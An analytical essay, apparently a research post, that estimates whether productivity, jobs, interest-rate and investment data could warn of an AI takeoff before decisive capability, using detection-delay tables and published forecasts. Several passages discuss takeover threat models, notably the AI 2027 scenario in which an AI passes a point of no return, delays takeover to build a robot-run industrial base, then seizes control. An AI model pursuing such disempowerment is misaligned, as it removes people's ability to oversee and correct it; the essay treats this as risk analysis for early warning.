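Economic models can predict either higher or lower interest rates ahead of transformative AI, depending on their assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households with more wealth when transformative AI arrives will control more of its labour. In the model, competition for that wealth raises interest rates to between 10% and 16% well before any breakthrough, compared with about 3% otherwise. The first explanation above, in which good news about AI lowers yields, comes from a later paper by Maresca.

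Stanford's tracker gave the real interest rate a "mild" reading in July 2026, meaning it was a little high, but by far less than the seven extra points in the table. The reading also does not fit easily with the study of model releases. If 30 falls of 0.1 points had lasted and added up, real rates would be about three points lower than otherwise, so either the falls faded or something larger was pushing rates up.

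High interest rates would reflect what investors believe, and investors can be very late to learn about work inside a laboratory. A jump of five percentage points or more in long-term real rates would deserve attention if war, default or inflation didn't explain it. Smaller movements are almost useless as a warning, because economists disagree about whether to expect a rise or a fall.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

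Jobs data could move before productivity does, because employers can stop hiring in a month, long before they have reorganised their work well enough to produce more. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares employment across them since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

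Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment up to June 2026 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages in the sample, employment rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread displacement.

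Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with work they still do themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations that require similar education, though education may be what makes a job easy for AI to learn. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised paper, they add that estimates which allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up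 the calculation.

Higher interest rates are the main rival explanation, since they discourage hiring and rose steeply in 2022 and 2023. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argue that rates affect employment in general but do not explain why the fall is so concentrated among new entrants. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. These are good arguments against interest rates being the only cause, but weaker arguments against their being one of several.

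In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compare 321 occupations. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 where people use AI most, and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find nearly the reverse, with the adjustment in employment and not in base pay. Occupation-wide averages could hide a fall in employment among the youngest workers, which may explain part of the disagreement about jobs but not the disagreement about pay.

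### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US published a broader estimate in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). It put US white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million if employment had stayed on its path from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too the cause was slower hiring, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible reasons besides AI.

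The figure of 1.5 million depends heavily on the assumed growth path. If something unrelated, such as an ageing workforce, slowed white-collar employment growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019, that would explain the whole gap. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on an assumed path, so it is stronger evidence that something changed in 2023.

Even so, jobs data can show changes that productivity data cannot. Suppose AI were responsible for all 1.5 million missing jobs and firms produced just as much without them. Since there are roughly 160 million American jobs, productivity would rise once, by about 0.9%. Spread over the three and a half years since April 2023, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from the usual noise in the data.

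The payroll figures also arrive fairly quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published data for June on 12 August, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now tracks the same groups of workers, with monthly updates planned. But recognising the pattern took much longer than publishing the data. Young workers began to fall behind at the start of 2023, and the first version of the paper appeared about ten quarters later, in August 2025, when the gap was already 15%. More than a year later, the dispute over its cause continues.

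The gap also doesn't closely follow the pace of AI progress. It took 32 months to reach 15%, or nearly half a point a month, and then widened by four points in 11 months, which is slightly slower. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled over roughly the later period. A takeoff confined to a few laboratories would not appear in these figures until the developers sold the results.

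### Investment shows what people expect

Spending on data centres is the most visible economic sign of AI, and the easiest to misread. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualised revenue. The company can pay only if its revenue grows enormously or investors keep supplying money, so the commitment is good evidence of what its managers expect.

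Economists have tried to use such spending to forecast growth. Andrews and Farboodi describe work by Wachter and Wachter (2026), who infer from large technology companies' spending and industry forecasts that these companies expect high GDP growth. The inferred growth rate is highly uncertain.

This spending is worth watching because the people who sign the contracts have seen models that outsiders have not, and they are risking money. But they may also fear falling behind a rival or want a lower price. Anthropic says its long-term contracts will replace short-term computing power that costs much more, which would make sense even with modest growth. The main problem is that investment cannot show when any capability arrives, and counting it as an achievement would produce a false alarm in every investment boom.

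### How much time could these series save?

The previous section's method for combining evidence gives a rough answer. With one false alarm allowed every 20 years, an alarm requires 4.4 units of evidence. If another series has moved in a way that is k times as likely when AI is raising growth as when it isn't, that movement already provides ln(k) units, and productivity data must provide only the remaining 4.4 − ln(k).

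The table assumes quarterly noise of 4 points. The last column shows the results if the other series is unrelated to AI, in which case the analyst has only lowered the standard of evidence.

| How strongly the other series favours AI (k) | Delay, sudden 5-point rise | Delay, growth rising 1 point a quarter | Time between false alarms if the series is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other series | 5.6 quarters | 7.5 quarters | 20 years |
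| 2 times | 4.7 quarters | 7.1 quarters | 10 years |
| 5 times | 3.5 quarters | 6.4 quarters | 4 years |
| 20 times | 1.8 quarters | 5.1 quarters | 1 year |

A factor of two seems fair for the jobs data, and five would be generous. The data fit what AI would do, but other causes could also explain them, and AI could keep young people out of work without raising growth much. A factor of five might be reasonable for revenue if the leading developers' combined revenue grew faster than tenfold a year for several consecutive quarters. There is no such signal now, since growth has slowed at the one company with detailed accounts. The factors for jobs and revenue should not simply be multiplied, because both series rise when firms adopt AI. For interest rates and investment, the factor should be close to one unless they move far more than they have so far.

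Jobs and revenue data together could therefore shorten the recognition delay D by about one quarter if growth rises gradually, and by about two after a large sudden rise. Using them would also mean a false alarm every four to ten years instead of every 20. They could shorten the delay further if they changed well before growth did. The jobs gap opened in 2023, but productivity is still growing at its long-run average, so nobody yet knows whether the gap is an early sign of faster growth or, if it is, how early.

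## Under which parameter values does the economic warning come first?

Economic data arrive in time if the takeoff duration T is longer than the sum of the deployment lag L, the recognition delay D and the publication lag P. Published estimates of T range from a few months to more than ten years, and those of L from about −3 to +5 years, so the answer depends on the combination of values. The calculations below use three values of D.

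| Lasting rise in annual growth | D | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 months | Simple formula for the CUSUM test |
| 5 points | 17 months | Simple formula for the CUSUM test |
| 1.7 points | 24 months | Time that Kahn and Rich's model took to recognise the changes of 1997 and 2005 |

P is one month throughout. The first two rows assume that growth jumps overnight, quarterly noise is 4 points, and analysts know the old growth rate and accept one false alarm every 20 years. Siegmund's more accurate approximation would cut the 17 months to 12, but the longer figure partly allows for real analysts not knowing in advance how large a rise to look for. Recognition takes only seven months longer in the 1.7-point row because Kahn and Rich combine three data series. With productivity data alone and the same noise, a rise of that size would take about four years to recognise.

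### Margins for takeoffs of six months to ten years

In the next table, T and L both start from the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC), and T ends at decisive capability. All values are in months. A negative margin means the convincing economic data come out too late.

| Lag (L) | Growth shift | Month in which the figures come out | Margin, 6-month takeoff | Margin, 1-year takeoff | Margin, 3-year takeoff | Margin, 10-year takeoff |
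|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −24 | 10 points | −19 | 25 | 31 | 55 | 139 |
| −24 | 5 points | −6 | 12 | 18 | 42 | 126 |
| −24 | 1.7 points | 1 | 5 | 11 | 35 | 119 |
| 6 | 10 points | 11 | −5 | 1 | 25 | 109 |
| 6 | 5 points | 24 | −18 | −12 | 12 | 96 |
| 6 | 1.7 points | 31 | −25 | −19 | 5 | 89 |
| 12 | 10 points | 17 | −11 | −5 | 19 | 103 |
| 12 | 5 points | 30 | −24 | −18 | 6 | 90 |
| 12 | 1.7 points | 37 | −31 | −25 | −1 | 83 |
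| 36 | 10 points | 41 | −35 | −29 | −5 | 79 |
| 36 | 5 points | 54 | −48 | −42 | −18 | 66 |
| 36 | 1.7 points | 61 | −55 | −49 | −25 | 59 |

A ten-year takeoff leaves about five years or more of warning in every row. A six-month takeoff leaves a warning only if growth shifted well before the takeoff began. A three-year takeoff may or may not leave one, and most of the disagreement about L is within the range where its value affects whether the warning comes first.

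American productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so a jump of 5 or 10 points almost certainly did not begin before the middle of that year. The top two rows are therefore unlikely unless an AC arrives in mid-2028 or later.

### Four cases

| Takeoff and growth shift | T | L | D | P | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, 10 points | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Three years, 5 points | 36 | 12 | 17 | 1 | 6 |
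| Three years, 1.7 points | 36 | 12 | 24 | 1 | −1 |
| One year, 1.7 points, starting two years early | 12 | −24 | 24 | 1 | 11 |

In the one-year takeoff with a 10-point shift, the economic figures and decisive capability arrive at about the same time. Statisticians report figures for whole quarters, so analysts would probably need two quarters of data, which makes D six months and the margin −1. Even this near-tie requires the economy to be growing by about 12% a year within six months of an AC.

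In the three-year takeoff with a 5-point shift, the warning comes half a year before the takeoff ends. Growth jumps in month 12, the quarter that confirms the shift ends in month 29, and its figures come out in month 30. If growth instead climbs by one point every quarter, analysts need about 22 months to recognise the change, which leaves almost no margin. If it climbs by two points a quarter, they need 14 months, and the margin is nine months.

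If the shift is only 1.7 points, Kahn and Rich's results suggest a delay of six to ten quarters, so the warning for the same takeoff could come anywhere from five months early to seven months late.

In the last case the takeoff lasts only a year, but the figures come out in its first month because growth shifted two years earlier. The margin is ten months longer than with a 10-point shift that starts late. However, analysts would learn only that productivity was growing about 1.7 points faster. The same thing happened in the late 1990s, and no takeoff followed. A government could easily misread the figures without other evidence connecting them with AI.

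### Which delay matters most

Adding a month to L, D or P has the same effect on the margin, but the three are not equally uncertain. The next table shows the latest month in which growth could shift and the figures would still arrive in time, where month 0 is the arrival of an AC. It also includes a one-point shift, for which Siegmund's approximation gives a D of 81 months when the noise is 4 points.

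| Growth shift | 6-month takeoff | 1-year takeoff | 3-year takeoff | 10-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 7 | 31 | 115 |
| 5 points | −12 | −6 | 18 | 102 |
| 1.7 points | −19 | −13 | 11 | 95 |
| 1 point | −76 | −70 | −46 | 38 |

Analysts recognise a 10-point shift in growth so quickly that whether the warning comes first depends almost entirely on the lag. Halving D would bring the warning forward by only two months. Better statistics could not help if growth shifted only after AI reached decisive capability, which might happen if a developer kept its best AI for its own research until then.

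For a one-point shift in growth, D is longer than the takeoff that most forecasts predict. The economic warning comes first only if growth began to rise years before takeoff or if takeoff lasts close to ten years. Cutting the noise from 4 points to 2.5 shortens D from 81 months to 51, but with a three-year takeoff, growth would still have to shift 16 months before the AC for the warning to come first.

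For growth effects between 1.7 and 10 points, D varies by only 20 months, while the plausible range of L covers eight years. Unless the effect is close to one point, it would therefore help more to know precisely when AI will affect growth than to know precisely by how much. The one-month publication lag matters only when the result is nearly a tie.

### Accepting more false alarms

Analysts can recognise a change sooner if they accept weaker evidence. The table uses Siegmund's approximation throughout. It assumes noise of 4 points for every shift except the smallest, where it assumes 2.5 points, which comes closest to Kahn and Rich's two years.

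| False alarms | D, 1.7 points | D, 5 points | D, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years | 28 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| One every 5 years | 15 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| One every 2 years | 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |

Accepting one false alarm every five years instead of one every 20 brings the warning 13 months earlier for a 1.7-point shift, four or five months earlier for a 5-point shift, and about one month earlier for a 10-point shift. In the three-year takeoff with a 1.7-point shift, the margin would rise from −1 month to about a year. The one-year takeoff with a 10-point shift would remain close to a tie. The two months in the last row are also unachievable in practice, because analysts need at least one full quarter of data.

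If nothing changes over three years, the chance of a false alarm is 14% at the strictest standard, 45% at the middle one and 78% at the loosest. A government could tolerate these false alarms if its first response were modest and easy to reverse, such as asking developers for more information. It could hardly halt AI development every few years because productivity figures had been high for a while.

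### Moving the start or the end of the clock

Suppose the three-year takeoff with a 5-point shift reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone in month 12, just as growth jumps. Counted from SAR, T is 24 months and L is zero, so the margin is still six months (24 − 0 − 17 − 1). Measuring T from SAR but L from AC would give −6 months, making a useful warning appear to come too late.

If the 36 months run to superintelligence (ASI), however, and AI reaches decisive capability six months earlier, the six-month margin disappears.

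In the *AI 2027* scenario, the point of no return comes at the end of 2027, but the AI does not take over until 2030. The forecaster Eli Lifland gives these dates in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and places the scenario's "industrial explosion" between them, in 2028 and 2029. AI first directs people to build things, and then robots build factories that make more robots. The AI delays the takeover to be sure that its industrial base can survive without people. Lifland says his group does not feel strongly about the length of this delay.

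If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, T, the time to the point of no return, is nine months. If growth jumps by 10 percentage points in January 2028, L is ten months, and convincing figures come out in June 2028, six months after the point of no return. The same figures would seem to give at least 19 months of warning if measured to the takeover in 2030, but the fastest growth in history would come in the two years after people had lost control.

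### Which published forecasts leave room for a warning?

The table compares the forecasts with these margins by giving the chance that takeoff lasts longer than one, three and ten years. Takeoff has to last about one year to leave room for a 10-point shift with a six-month lag, about three years for a 1.7-point shift with a one-year lag, and about ten years for a 1.7-point shift with an eight-year lag. An eight-year lag is within the range for a J-curve like those of earlier technologies.

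| Forecast | Start and end | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| Davidson, requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Davidson, requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in AI research | 90% | 70% | 30% |
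| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | AC to ASI | 74% | 57% | – |
| Lifland's own view | AC to ASI | 70% | 40% | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder to ASI | About 50% | – | At least 10% |
| Forethought | AI replaces researchers, to 3 years' progress | 43% | – | – |
| Forethought | AI replaces researchers, to 10 years' progress | 82% | – | – |

Lifland's ten-year figure comes from AXRP, where he put his 80th percentile at ten years or a bit more. The other figures for his model and his own view come from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update.

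Averaging the rows would not make sense, because they measure different intervals. The lag also has to start from each row's own milestone. For instance, AI that can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks is more likely to be raising growth already than AI that has only automated coding at one company.

Whether a warning comes in time depends more on the assumed lag than on the choice of forecaster. Under Lifland's forecast, 70% of takeoffs last long enough for a warning if AI adds 10 percentage points to growth within six months of an AC. The share falls to 40% if the increase is 1.7 points and comes after a year, and to about 20% if firms need eight years to reorganise. If growth had already risen by 1.7 points two years before the AC, almost every takeoff would last long enough.

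"Room" means only that the figures come out before the end point. If a government needs another year to act after the figures come out, takeoff must last at least 23 months in the case with a 10-point shift and a six-month lag. Open Philanthropy's more detailed list of Davidson's percentiles gives a 20% chance that takeoff lasts under 0.8 years and a 50% chance that it lasts under three years. Interpolating between these gives about a 60% chance that it lasts at least 23 months, compared with a 75% chance that it lasts at least a year.

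The shares are also calculated with the same L for every length of takeoff, although the same obstacles might delay both. The forecasts in the table all predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures forecasters to expect faster progress, so the shares may be too high.

Subtracting one forecast date from another can give a badly wrong estimate of T. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median dates for AC and for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. As in the April 2025 forecast, the small chance that a step takes very long pushes the median of the total above the sum of the medians. With a 5-point shift and a lag of 12 months, using three years for T gives a warning of six months, while using the 1.25-year median gives −15 months.

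### What happened between 2024 and 2026

The past three years are a partial test of whether economic data or direct measurements of AI show acceleration first. In November 2026, METR reported the twofold speed-up at Anthropic, about 13 months after it began.

Detection could be faster still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from different tests on a common scale, simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress. Its method detected the change after about three months. A larger acceleration hardly shortened the delay, perhaps because analysts still have to wait for new models. Noise mattered more, and an eightfold increase made detection take about four times as long. In the simple formula for economic growth, the same increase would make it take 64 times as long.

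The economic data showed no such signal. Early in 2026, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* contrasted models' ability to complete hours-long tasks with their small effect on output. Fortune (2026) reported in May that, by many measures, productivity growth had barely changed in recent years. The growth indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker were still neutral in July.

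This does not show which signal would come first in a takeoff. Nobody has announced an Automated Coder, so the periods that T and L measure have probably not begun, and growth should still look normal under any view with a positive lag. A twofold acceleration at one company is also a much smaller event than the automation of AI research.

The period is a better test of the views with negative lags, but only if an AC arrives soon. If it arrives in 2027, the view that AI automates ordinary work first implies that growth shifted by 2024 at the latest, and the version of Christiano's model in which AI output triples every year implies a shift between 2024 and 2026. The data are evidence against a large shift in those years. If the AC arrives in 2035 instead, the data are almost no evidence for or against either view.

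They also cannot rule out a small shift. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts annual productivity growth at about 1.3% from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022. Detecting a rise of 1.1 percentage points takes 16 to 25 quarters by Siegmund's approximation, and at most 19 have passed since the start of 2022. So the data would probably look inconclusive even if the rise were real and lasting.

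AI might not be the cause. According to CSIS, the pattern across industries looks more like an ordinary adjustment, in which firms shed workers they had kept in 2020 and 2021 while waiting for demand to recover. However, RAND notes that productivity gains usually lag behind technological breakthroughs, so a large effect could come later.

The episode does show that direct measurement can detect a change in AI progress while the economic figures remain ambiguous. This advantage depended on METR's access to internal data.

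### Other attempts at the comparison

The closest published work is *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which examines how early an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, and how a deployment lag changes an intelligence explosion. It starts from the same kind of feedback law as the models of a software intelligence explosion, in which technology becomes infinite at a finite date when r is above 1. The paper adds randomness to this law, which produces a range of possible dates.

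The warning margin treats L as a delay between AI and the rest of the economy, with no effect on T. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* instead considers a delay that acts on the explosion itself. If each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AIs that do the research, research effort depends on an earlier, finite level of technology. Technology can then grow extremely fast, but as long as discoveries keep getting harder to find, it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Slow deployment inside AI companies would therefore lengthen T, and the table would be too pessimistic. But developers can use a new model for their own research almost at once, so the correction is probably much smaller than the years other firms might need to adopt it.

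The paper also tests a sample of fixed size, whereas a CUSUM test rechecks the data every quarter. The paper derives a cube-root law for detection, and the formula for recognising a gradual rise in economic growth is also a cube root.

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives about a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to world output. That is about 3% of output and corresponds to automating roughly 6% of cognitive tasks. One reason Davidson does not put the chance higher is that developers will train AI to be useful at work and, with luck, not to seize power.

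Even in the other 85% of cases, economic data might not give a warning in time. If AI added the $3 trillion over three years, growth would be about one point higher, and analysts could need more than three years to recognise it. Davidson also assumed AGI was unlikely before 2030, which would give AI more time to raise output first. Forecasters now expect AI to automate AI research much sooner, so 15% is probably too low.

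*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI may barely affect output until the last moment. This counts against the rows with a lag of −24 months, and most strongly against a large early shift. A rise of 1.7 points would hardly be visible on a graph of world output that goes on to double within a year, but it could still give the warning in time if it started early enough.
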